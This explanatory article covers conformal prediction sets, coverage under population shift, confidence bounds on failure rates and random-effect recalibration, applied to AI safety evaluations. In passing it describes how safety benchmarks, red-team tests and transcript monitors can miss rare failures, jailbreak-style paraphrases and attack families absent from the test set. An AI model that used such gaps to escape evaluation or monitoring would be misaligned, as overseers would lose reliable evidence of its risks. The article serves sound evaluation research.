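# Whether prediction sets keep their coverage on a new population, and what this means for carrying AI safety evaluation results over to deployment

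## What does a prediction set promise, and about which population?

A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes for a new case, built to contain the true outcome with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might predict with 90% probability that tomorrow's maximum temperature will be between 14 and 19 degrees. Statisticians call the stated probability the nominal coverage and write it 1 − α, where α is the share of misses the user will tolerate. The set is usually an interval if the outcome is a number, and a list of labels if it is a category.

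The probability always refers to some population. People build a prediction set from cases in a source population, on which they fitted or evaluated a model, and they often want to make a claim about a different population, the target. Safety evaluations of AI systems have the same structure. Testers give a system hundreds or thousands of prompts and count the failures, and someone then decides whether to release it. The source population is the test prompts, together with the way the testers produced them, and the target population is the inputs the system receives in deployment. These populations can differ in practice, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

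### A set built from nineteen scores

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into prediction sets. The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, takes only a few steps. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets them out in general form, and an invented example can show how they work.

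Suppose a model reads a prompt and forecasts the harmfulness grade, from 0 to 100, that a human reviewer will give to an AI system's answer. The developer has fitted this model on older data and leaves it alone from now on. She takes 19 fresh prompts for which she has the reviewers' grades, the calibration cases, and computes a score for each: the absolute gap between forecast and grade. In increasing order the scores are

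1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24, 38.

With n calibration cases sorted from lowest to highest score, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here n is 19, so for 90% coverage the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th score is 24. The prediction set for any new prompt is the forecast plus or minus 24. If the model forecasts a grade of 40, the set runs from 16 to 64.

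The 90% coverage depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the 19 calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. The new case's score is still unknown, but including it makes 20 scores. Under exchangeability, and leaving ties aside, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 20. It is no larger than 24 exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) note in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that without ties it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

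The coverage guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its large scores make the sets wide. But the number of calibration cases limits how much coverage the developer can usefully ask for. If she had asked for 99%, the threshold would have been the 20th-smallest score, and she had only 19. In that case the threshold is set to infinity and the set contains every possible grade, which is valid but useless. She would need at least 99 calibration cases to get a finite threshold.

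Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Nineteen prompts from a red team (testers who attack a system on purpose) followed by one prompt from an ordinary user are not exchangeable, because the ordinary user's prompt always comes last. The literature often describes conformal prediction as "distribution-free", meaning that the distribution the draws share can have any shape. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing this with robustness to a change of distribution, and they count exchangeability as a strong assumption in itself.

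### Ninety per cent of what?

The 90% in the example is marginal coverage, an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn and all the new prompts she might meet. Coverage can be lower than 90% for the particular sample she drew, or for some kinds of prompts.

She draws only one calibration sample, and her coverage depends on which one she draws. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, that coverage follows a Beta distribution, with parameters 18 and 2 in this example. Its mean is the intended 90%, but its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points. Roughly 42% of calibration samples give true coverage below 90%, and about 8% give coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to just under one percentage point.

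A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee deals with this by adding a second probability: with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample, coverage on new cases is at least 1 − α. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) obtains this guarantee by running the ordinary method with a smaller tolerated miss rate, α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For 90% coverage with 95% confidence from 1,000 cases, this lowers the tolerated miss rate from 10% to about 6.1%, so the method is run at 93.9% coverage. With fewer than about 150 cases, the amount to subtract exceeds 10 points and the adjustment fails. The adjustment also requires independent cases, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the distribution of calibration scores approaches the population's. This form of guarantee is more natural for a safety evaluation, which usually happens once per release.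 Confidence bounds on a failure rate (the share of cases in a named population that the evaluation counts as failures) have the same form.

Coverage is also averaged over inputs. Vovk imagines a predictor that errs 5% of the time overall, but 10% of the time for men and never for women, so 5% is not the error rate for either group. Rare groups can fare far worse. If 5% of prompts are in an uncommon language and coverage on the rest is 94%, overall coverage can be 90% even when coverage in the uncommon language is only 14%.

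If the groups are chosen in advance, computing a separate threshold for each group from only its own calibration cases makes the guarantee hold within each group. This requires enough calibration cases in every group. At 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine gets an infinite threshold.

No such remedy exists for coverage at every single input, unless inputs recur exactly. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the full proof, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose a method achieved 90% coverage at every input, whatever the population. Take a population in which no exact input ever recurs, and pick any input x and outcome y, however absurd. Alter the population slightly, so that a case is exactly the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε. In the altered population the outcome at x is certain to be y, so the method must include y in its set at x at least 90% of the time. But n cases from the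 altered population are indistinguishable from n cases from the original, except with probability at most nε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. The method must therefore also include y at x at least 90% of the time in the original population, and the same is true of every other outcome. If outcomes are numerical, the set at x is infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

Marginal coverage implies little about individual inputs. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses an elementary inequality to show that coverage is at least 1 − α/δ for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. Here δ is a share of inputs, whereas earlier it was the probability of drawing a bad calibration sample. At 95% nominal coverage, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%, but the bound for 95% of inputs is zero. These are shares of the source population, and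 the remaining 10% of inputs, which have no useful lower bound on their coverage, could make up most of the target population.

### How populations differ

Suppose each case has an input X, such as a prompt, and an outcome Y, such as whether the system's answer is harmful. Two populations can differ in several ways, which call for different repairs.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the outcome probabilities for a given input stay the same. For example, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares the prompts in a safety-training set with those in three public benchmarks. Harm categories that each account for under 5% of the training set together make up 14% of it but 39% of the benchmark prompts. Models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of benchmark prompts in these rare categories and 16.5% in the others, before the paper's training method lowered both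 rates. If those two initial rates stay fixed, the same models have an overall failure rate of 18.3% with the training set's mix of categories and 21.6% with the benchmarks' mix. But a classifier could tell the two sets of prompts apart almost perfectly, so they differ in much more than their categories, and it isn't safe to assume that the rates stay fixed.

Similarly, prediction sets can lose coverage when the population changes. Tibshirani and colleagues calibrated 90% intervals on measurements of aircraft-wing noise and applied them to fresh data over 5,000 random splits. Average coverage was 90.2% when the fresh data had the same mix of inputs, but fell to 82.2% when they resampled the fresh data to favour certain inputs.

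Label shift is a change in the mix of outcomes, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, a monitor might flag 90% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones, in both testing and deployment. If half the test transcripts are harmful, about 95% of the flags in the test are correct. If only one in a thousand deployment transcripts is harmful, less than 2% of the flags in deployment are correct.

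Conditional shift is a change in the outcome probabilities for a given input. Label shift usually changes these probabilities too, but there the new mix of outcomes determines how they change. A model may refuse a request in a bare chat window and comply with the same request when it runs inside an agent with tools and a long instruction from the operator. It may also pick the safe option in a multiple-choice test but write something unsafe when it answers freely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) argues that most critiques of safety benchmarks have overlooked response format. It cites Mou and colleagues, who found that safety alignment does not generalise well across types of task and prompt.

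The type of shift depends partly on what counts as the input. If the operator's instruction is part of the input, a new instruction changes the mix of inputs, and the problem becomes covariate shift. Classifying it this way may not help, because the testers may never have tried the new instruction and so would have no data on those inputs.

### Why source data alone bound nothing

Even a very large evaluation does not put a limit on the failure rate in deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this with a counterexample.

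Suppose a system fails on every input in some region A and on none outside it, and that A accounts for one test prompt in 100,000 but 99% of what users send. The failure rate is then 0.001% in the source population and 99% in the target. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts will find no failure with probability 99%. A larger evaluation doesn't rule out the problem, because for any number n of prompts, one can construct the same case with A making up 1/(100n) of the source population, and the chance of finding no failure is again 99%. The same problem affects prediction sets. If scores are small outside A and enormous inside it, a threshold calibrated on source data will typically cover at least 90% of source cases and about 1% of target cases.

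The example is contrived, but it meets several conditions that one might have hoped would rule it out. Each input has the same outcome in both populations, so this is pure covariate shift. Every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, a condition known as overlap. A single rule, "fails in A and nowhere else", predicts perfectly in both populations. Research on domain adaptation, the study of learning in one population for use in another, has reached the same result in general form. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examined which assumptions about the two populations such learning needs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) summarises the results as showing that covariate shift and a predictor that does well in both populations are not enough together, and that the two distributions of inputs must also be close, in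 a sense that depends on the predictors under consideration.

Kaur compared two standard collections of harmful prompts used in safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which is what matters for catastrophic misuse.

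Any method that carries a guarantee from one population to another therefore has to add a linking assumption, a premise about how the two are related. Exchangeability is the simplest, since it amounts to saying that nothing has changed. It is not the only one possible: Prinster and colleagues prove that conformal sets can keep their coverage under practically any joint distribution of the data, provided one knows that distribution, which in general nobody does. Source data alone cannot confirm a linking assumption, because one can rearrange the target as in the counterexample and leave the source untouched. The main candidates are these:

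- Reweighting by input assumes covariate shift with overlap, and importance weights (how much more common each input is in the target than in the source) that one knows or can estimate well.
- Reweighting by outcome assumes label shift, and some way to learn the new mix of outcomes.
- Random-effect recalibration, as in the method RECaST (Random Effect Calibration of Source to Target), assumes that multiplying the source model's output by a quantity that varies randomly from case to case describes the target, and that a small target sample with known outcomes is enough to learn how that quantity varies.
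- Worst-case bounds assume that the target lies within a stated distance of the source.
- Learning from many populations assumes that the new population is exchangeable with earlier ones for which outcomes are available.

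## Does correct coverage bound a failure rate?

A predictor's coverage is the share of its prediction sets that contain the true outcome, which here is whether the AI system fails in a given case. Coverage of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the system fails in at most 5% of cases. A predictor that correctly forecasts the outcome for every prompt has 100% coverage, even if the system fails on 40% of them.

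The confusion is more dangerous when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails in 1% of cases and the predictor always predicts "no failure". Its sets contain the true outcome 99% of the time, which is above a nominal 95%, but they miss every failure.

Let π be the failure rate and m the share of failures that the sets miss. Those misses alone make up a share πm of all cases, so a guarantee that the sets miss at most a share α of all cases implies only that m is at most α/π. If α is 5% and π is 20%, the sets can miss up to a quarter of the failures. If π is at or below α, they can miss all of them.

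Conformal prediction doesn't have to concentrate its misses in the rarer outcome, but in practice it often does, because the common outcome supplies most of the calibration scores and so largely sets the threshold. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, calibrated 90% sets on four chemical datasets, each with one class rarer than the other. The rarer class made up 46%, 23%, 16% and 8% of compounds, and its coverage was 89.4%, 64.8%, 38.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In the last dataset, the rarer class was drugs that failed clinical trials for toxicity, and the sets left out the correct label for nearly all of them.

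In the dataset with a 23% minority, overall coverage was 90.2% and coverage of the common class was 98.1%, which is 7.9 points higher. Because the common class was 3.26 times as large as the rare one, coverage of the rare class had to be about 3.26 × 7.9, or 26 points, below the overall figure. The underlying models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated and overall accuracy stayed high, so a team that checked only the usual summary numbers would have missed the shortfall. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports the same pattern in skin images, where the prediction sets met the overall guarantee but under-covered melanoma.

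### Coverage among the failures

One remedy is to treat failures and non-failures as separate groups, each with its own threshold, so that at least 95% of the cases that fail have "failure" in their set. The outcome of a new case is unknown, so the developer tests each possible outcome against its own threshold and keeps those that pass. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared this method with the ordinary single-threshold one on 15 imbalanced datasets, including card fraud and truck-component failure. With a single threshold, coverage of the rare class fell below 1% in the worst cases. Separate thresholds raised average coverage of that class by 61.7 percentage points.

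The guarantee holds separately for each outcome, so it survives a change in how common failures are, provided that the failures themselves look the same (label shift). But to be useful at 95% coverage, it needs at least 19 failures in the calibration data, which takes about 1,900 cases if 1% fail and 19,000 if 0.1% fail. With fewer failures, every set includes "failure". *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that even above the minimum, thresholds based on a handful of cases are noisy and often make the sets far too large. In the clinical-trial data, using a separate threshold for each label raised coverage of toxic drugs to 94.6%, but the average set then held 1.75 of the two possible labels. At least three-quarters of the compounds must have received both labels, so someone would still have to decide whether those compounds were toxic.

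*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a second remedy, which extends the conformal method from misses to any bounded loss that shrinks as the set grows. For example, a monitor might flag suspicious steps in transcripts of an AI agent's work, and the loss for a transcript might be the share of harmful steps left unflagged. The developer lowers the monitor's threshold until (n × average loss + B)/(n + 1) is at most the tolerance α, where the average is over n calibration transcripts and B is the largest possible loss. With 199 transcripts, a B of 1 and a tolerance of 5%, the calibration average must be no more than 9/199, about 4.5%. The expected loss on a new transcript is then at most 5%.

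This guarantee can also be of little use when harm is rare. If only 1% of transcripts contain a harmful step and the rest count as zero loss, a monitor that never flags anything has an expected loss of 1%, which meets any target of 1% or higher. The developer has to average over only the transcripts that contain harm, and again needs enough of them.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, like marginal coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts it with risk-controlling prediction sets, which first compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss. Over repeated sampling, this bound exceeds the true expected loss with a stated probability. Both methods limit how many failures a monitor misses, but a developer who wants to know how often the system fails has to bound that rate directly.

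### Bounding the rate itself

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the rate at which prediction sets miss the true outcome is itself an expected loss. This miss rate equals the failure rate in one case, when the set is always "no failure", because that set misses exactly when the system fails. Ordinary conformal prediction starts from a tolerated miss rate and constructs sets to meet it, but here the set is fixed and the developer wants an upper confidence bound on its miss rate.

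Suppose she draws n prompts independently from the source population and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. It equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were higher than this value, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%, so a developer who reports this value as her bound will be wrong at most 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

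With k failures instead of none, the exact binomial bound (also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound) applies the same reasoning to "k failures or fewer". It is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57% with no failures, 0.91% with one and 1.21% with two. The observed rates in the last two cases are 0.19% and 0.38%, so the bound is several times the observed rate when failures are this few.

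The figure of 520 prompts is the size of AdvBench, one of the benchmarks Kaur examined. A bound of 0.57% is informative, but it still allows failure rates that matter a great deal at scale. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight test suites in the audit contains. The table extends the calculation to other test sizes.

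| Prompts, none failed | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 1,000 fails | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 10,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 5.0% | 74.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | below 0.01% | 36.8% |

Exchangeability alone gives a smaller number, but it bounds a probability calculated before the test begins, not the failure rate of a system that has passed. If exactly one of 521 exchangeable prompts produces a failure, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that the first 520 pass and the next one fails is at most 1/521, or 0.19%. Even a system that fails half the time satisfies this bound, because it almost never passes all 520 prompts.

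The 0.57% bound also does not mean that the tested model has a 95% chance of a lower failure rate, because that probability depends on a prior belief about the rate. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should shift such a belief. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000, so it hardly changes the odds between them. Shifting those odds tenfold would take 4,602 clean prompts, compared with 458 if the two rates were 1% and 0.5%. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of a given rate relative to one half as large if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

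This limit applies to prompts that rarely produce a failure under either hypothesis. Kaur illustrates a better test with a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Getting the same drop from passive prompts would take roughly 4,400 of them without a failure, if an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. The figures are invented, and measuring real ones would require a reference model already known to be unsafe. The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker tries, because each attempt builds on the last.

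### When the prompts are not independent

Benchmark prompts also share sources. A benchmark often contains many prompts built from one template, such as a role-play story with a different request inserted each time, and a model that resists one version tends to resist the others. This correlation reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. The standard correction divides the sample size n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template.

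With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Using 274 in the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns against relying on this adjustment alone, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the binomial formula requires a count of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate and these rates follow a Beta distribution.

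In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.1 means that the two parameters of the Beta distribution sum to 9. If the average failure rate is p, the probability that all ten prompts from one template pass is the product of 1 − 9p/(9 + j) for j from 0 to 9. Raising this product to the 52nd power gives the probability that all 52 templates pass. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper bound of 0.82% on p, so the cruder correction is cautious here. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts on average passes all 520 prompts 69.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% if the prompts were independent. Reducing the 69.5% to 5% takes 429 templates, or 4,290 prompts.

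A run with no failures contains no information about ρ, since every outcome is the same. The developer has to estimate ρ from earlier tests that did produce failures, or assume a value. In the extreme case where each template either always fails or never does, 520 prompts give only as much information as 52 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate is 5.6%.

Sampling several responses to each prompt raises the same issue. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats repeated responses as independent trials to estimate a failure rate per response, but cautions that correlation between them would make the stated uncertainty too small. The failure count must also use the same unit as the trial count. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported problems on four of 328 prompts after sampling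 five responses to each. That supports an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with problems. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of bad responses.

The choice of unit can change the result greatly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful queries to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely response, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% over 10,000 random samples per query. Rewording also changed the results. The worst of 25 paraphrases of one query about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer by Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

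### Forecasting the worst of many more queries

A bound on the average rate therefore says little about the most dangerous query among millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast it from a small test in which nothing fails. They use the fact that a query which produced a safe answer may still have been close to producing a harmful one. For each test query they estimate its elicitation probability, the probability p that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

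ψ = −log(−log p).

They then use only the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is nearly a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is high. They fit that line and extend it to rarer queries. The forecast for n queries is the score that one query in n would exceed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and on a straight line it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold step in rarity. The exponents for one query in 10,000 and one in 100,000 are then about 2.67 and 1.78, giving probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A test that took one response per query would almost certainly have shown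 no failure, yet the line forecasts that the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit a failure about once in 60 attempts.

The same line also forecasts how often a query's elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the probability that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour. This second probability can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce the behaviour, because the small risks add up across responses.

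Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been off by a very large factor. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Unlike the binomial bound, the forecast has no stated confidence level.

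Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. The forecasts remained accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They sampled from a version of the model that they had deliberately made less safe, then reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates on 30% of a set of reworded queries predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well, but they split the set at random, so paraphrases of the same question will usually have ended up in both parts.

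That is an easy case. Jones and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, that test and deployment queries come from one distribution and differ only in number. They suggest taking suitable queries from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two requirements beyond a shared distribution. The straight line must continue as far as the deployment size, and the test must contain the kinds of query that produce the highest scores in deployment. Suppose one especially effective kind of attack makes up one query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, while 90,000 deployment queries contain about nine examples. If the test misses it, the line describes only the other queries, however well it fits them.

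Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open-weight models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. However, they fitted the line to tests of only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and an offensive first word is very different from instructions for a weapon. The errors may therefore differ in size with larger tests or more dangerous outputs.

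They also broke the shared-distribution assumption on purpose, in a game where a model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They prove that two populations can be arbitrarily close on two standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their worst case, if the deployment is large enough.

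## How does random-effect recalibration adapt a source model to a target population?

A few graded cases from deployment can show how deployment differs from the test, which test data alone cannot do. These cases are usually too few to fit a new model, so random-effect recalibration keeps the model fitted on the source population and corrects it with a random multiplier.

*Transfer Learning with Uncertainty Quantification* (Hickey, Williams and Hector, 2024) introduces one such method, RECaST, designed with hospitals in mind. A large research hospital has enough records to fit a good predictive model. A small rural hospital may treat or record patients differently, so the model may need correcting there, but the hospital has too few patients to fit its own. RECaST needs only the large hospital's fitted model and data from some of the small hospital's patients with known outcomes, so the large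 hospital doesn't have to share its patient records.

### A random multiplier for each case

Let f(x) be the source model's output for an input x, and g(x) the output of the true target model, which nobody knows. Both models take the same kinds of input. RECaST works with their ratio,

β = g(x) / f(x).

If β is 1 for every input, the source model already suits the target. As long as f(x) isn't zero, g(x) equals βf(x) by definition, so writing it this way requires almost no assumptions. RECaST's main assumption is that the values of β in different cases are independent draws from one probability distribution. This distribution has only two parameters, whereas fitting a whole target model might mean learning millions.

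For a numerical outcome Y, such as a harmfulness grade, the model is

Y = βf(x) + σU,

where U is a standard normal draw and σ sets the size of the noise. The developer has to estimate σ from the target sample too. For a yes/no outcome, with Y = 1 for a failure and Y = 0 otherwise, the model is

P(Y = 1) = expit(βf(x)), where expit(z) = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

Here f(x) is the log-odds of failure, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and expit turns log-odds back into a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, −2 to about 12%, and −7 to about 0.09%. (In their general set-up, Hickey and colleagues write f as a probability for yes/no outcomes. The equation above needs log-odds, because with f between 0 and 1, a β of 1 would always give a failure probability above 50%.)

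Suppose the source model's log-odds of failure for a conversation are −2. A β of 1 leaves the failure probability at 12%. A β of 2 makes the prediction more extreme, with log-odds of −4 and a probability of 1.8%. A β of 0.5 pulls the prediction towards 50%, giving 27%. A β of −1 reverses it, giving 88%. If the source log-odds are 0, the prediction stays at 50% whatever β is.

### Why the multiplier follows a Cauchy distribution

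A lemma about linear models motivates the choice of distribution for β. Suppose each input x is a list of numbers, all independent standard normal draws, and each model multiplies these numbers by its own coefficients and adds up the results. Write θ_S for the list of source coefficients and θ_T for the target's, so that f(x) = x·θ_S and g(x) = x·θ_T. Then β follows a Cauchy distribution with centre δ and scale γ, where

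δ = (θ_T·θ_S) / ‖θ_S‖²,

γ = √(‖θ_S‖²‖θ_T‖² − (θ_T·θ_S)²) / ‖θ_S‖²,

and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. Half of all draws fall within γ of the centre, and 95% fall within 12.7γ. The tails are so heavy that the distribution has no mean.

For the proof, split θ_T into a part parallel to θ_S and a remainder r at right angles to it:

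θ_T = δθ_S + r, with r·θ_S = 0.

Taking the product of both sides with θ_S gives the formula for δ. Multiplying by x and dividing by x·θ_S then gives

β = δ + (x·r) / (x·θ_S).

The numerator and denominator of the last fraction are both normal with mean zero, and their covariance is r·θ_S, which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent. Their standard deviations are ‖r‖ and ‖θ_S‖, so the fraction equals ‖r‖/‖θ_S‖ times the ratio of two independent standard normal draws. MathWorld's *Normal Ratio Distribution* derives the distribution of such a ratio by integrating over the denominator. In the standard case, the density at u is

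(1/π) ∫ y exp(−y²(1 + u²)/2) dy = 1 / (π(1 + u²)), with y running from 0 to infinity,

which is the Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 1. Hence β is Cauchy with centre δ and scale ‖r‖/‖θ_S‖. By Pythagoras, ‖r‖² = ‖θ_T‖² − δ²‖θ_S‖², and substituting this gives the formula for γ.

A small example shows what δ and γ measure. If θ_S = (2, 0) and θ_T = (2, 1), then δ = 4/4 = 1 and γ = √(4 × 5 − 16)/4 = 0.5. Both models give the first input the same weight, but only the target model uses the second input. The source model is right on average, and γ measures the scatter that the missing input causes.

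If instead θ_T = (0, 2), then δ = 0 and γ = √(4 × 4 − 0)/4 = 1. The target outcome depends only on the input that the source model ignores. The ratio β is as likely to be negative as positive, so f(x) contains no information about the outcome.

If φ is the angle between the two lists of coefficients, then γ/δ = tan φ. When the target coefficients are a positive multiple of the source coefficients, φ and γ are zero and β is the same for every input.

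Real models are rarely linear and their inputs are rarely normal, but Hickey and colleagues argue that many models are approximately linear, and that a weighted sum of many standardised inputs is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. They also see the heavy tails as an advantage, because heavy tails let β take extreme values where the two populations differ greatly, which widens the prediction sets and improves their coverage.

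### From a small target sample to a prediction set

RECaST estimates δ and γ by Bayesian inference, which requires a prior distribution for each. The prior for δ is normal and centred on 1, the value at which the source model needs no rescaling, and the prior for γ is log-normal, which keeps it positive. A developer with good reason to think the populations are similar can give δ a prior with a small variance and concentrate the prior for γ near zero. Hickey and colleagues instead chose very diffuse priors, with a standard deviation of 20 for δ and 3 for the logarithm of γ. Before any target data are used, these priors give β a 48% to 50% chance of being negative, so they barely favour the source model.

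The posterior distribution combines the prior with the target sample. For yes/no outcomes y₁, …, yₙ with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it is proportional to

π(δ, γ) × ∏ ∫ P(yᵢ | β, xᵢ) Cauchy(β | δ, γ) dβ,

where π(δ, γ) is the prior, the product runs over the n target cases and each integral runs over all values of β. Nobody observes β itself, so the formula averages over it. Each integral has only one dimension, and a computer can evaluate it quickly.

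In an invented example, one target conversation has source log-odds of −3, or a 4.7% chance of failure. With δ equal to 1, the target model gives the same probability if γ is almost zero, but about 19% if γ is 0.5, after averaging over β. A failure in this conversation therefore raises the posterior odds of the larger γ relative to the smaller one about fourfold. A safe answer lowers those odds by about 15%, so it takes eight or nine safe answers at the same log-odds to cancel one failure.

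The posterior has no simple formula, so RECaST samples from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves at random among values of δ and γ and visits them in proportion to their posterior probability. Hickey and colleagues ran it for 100,000 steps and kept 300 evenly spaced pairs from the last 50,000. To predict the outcome for a new input x, they then ran three nested loops:

1. Take each of the 300 pairs (δ, γ) in turn.
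2. For each pair, draw 300 values of β from the Cauchy distribution with that centre and scale.
3. For each β, simulate 300 outcomes from the model, using βf(x).

This produces 27 million simulated outcomes for each new case. The outer loop represents uncertainty about how the populations are related, the middle loop represents variation between cases, and the inner loop represents the randomness that remains once β is fixed. For yes/no outcomes, a developer could skip the inner loop and average expit(βf(x)) directly.

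For a numerical outcome, the prediction set comes from the quantiles of the simulated outcomes. Because β multiplies f(x), it widens the interval more when the source prediction is larger. If we ignore σ and set δ = 1 and γ = 0.05, a 95% interval runs from about 15 to 65 around a source prediction of 40, and from about 1.5 to 6.5 around a prediction of 4.

For a yes/no outcome, let p̃ be the share of simulated outcomes that are failures. At nominal coverage 1 − α above 50%, the set is

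- {0}, meaning "no failure", if 1 − p̃ is at least 1 − α;
- {1}, meaning "failure", if p̃ is at least 1 − α;
- {0, 1} otherwise.

At the 95% level, the rule gives {0} when p̃ is at most 5% and {1} when it is at least 95%. The stated 95% is a probability under the fitted model and its priors, so it differs from the conformal guarantee. However, Hickey and colleagues prove that actual coverage approaches 95% in one linear setting.

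### Recalibrating a model fitted on red-team data

In a safety evaluation, f could be a classifier that red-teamers fitted to their results. It takes features of a conversation, such as its topic, language and length, and returns the log-odds that the AI system fails. The target sample would be perhaps 50 deployment conversations, drawn at random and graded by the same standard. If the developer grades only conversations that users reported, she recalibrates the model to those rather than to deployment as a whole.

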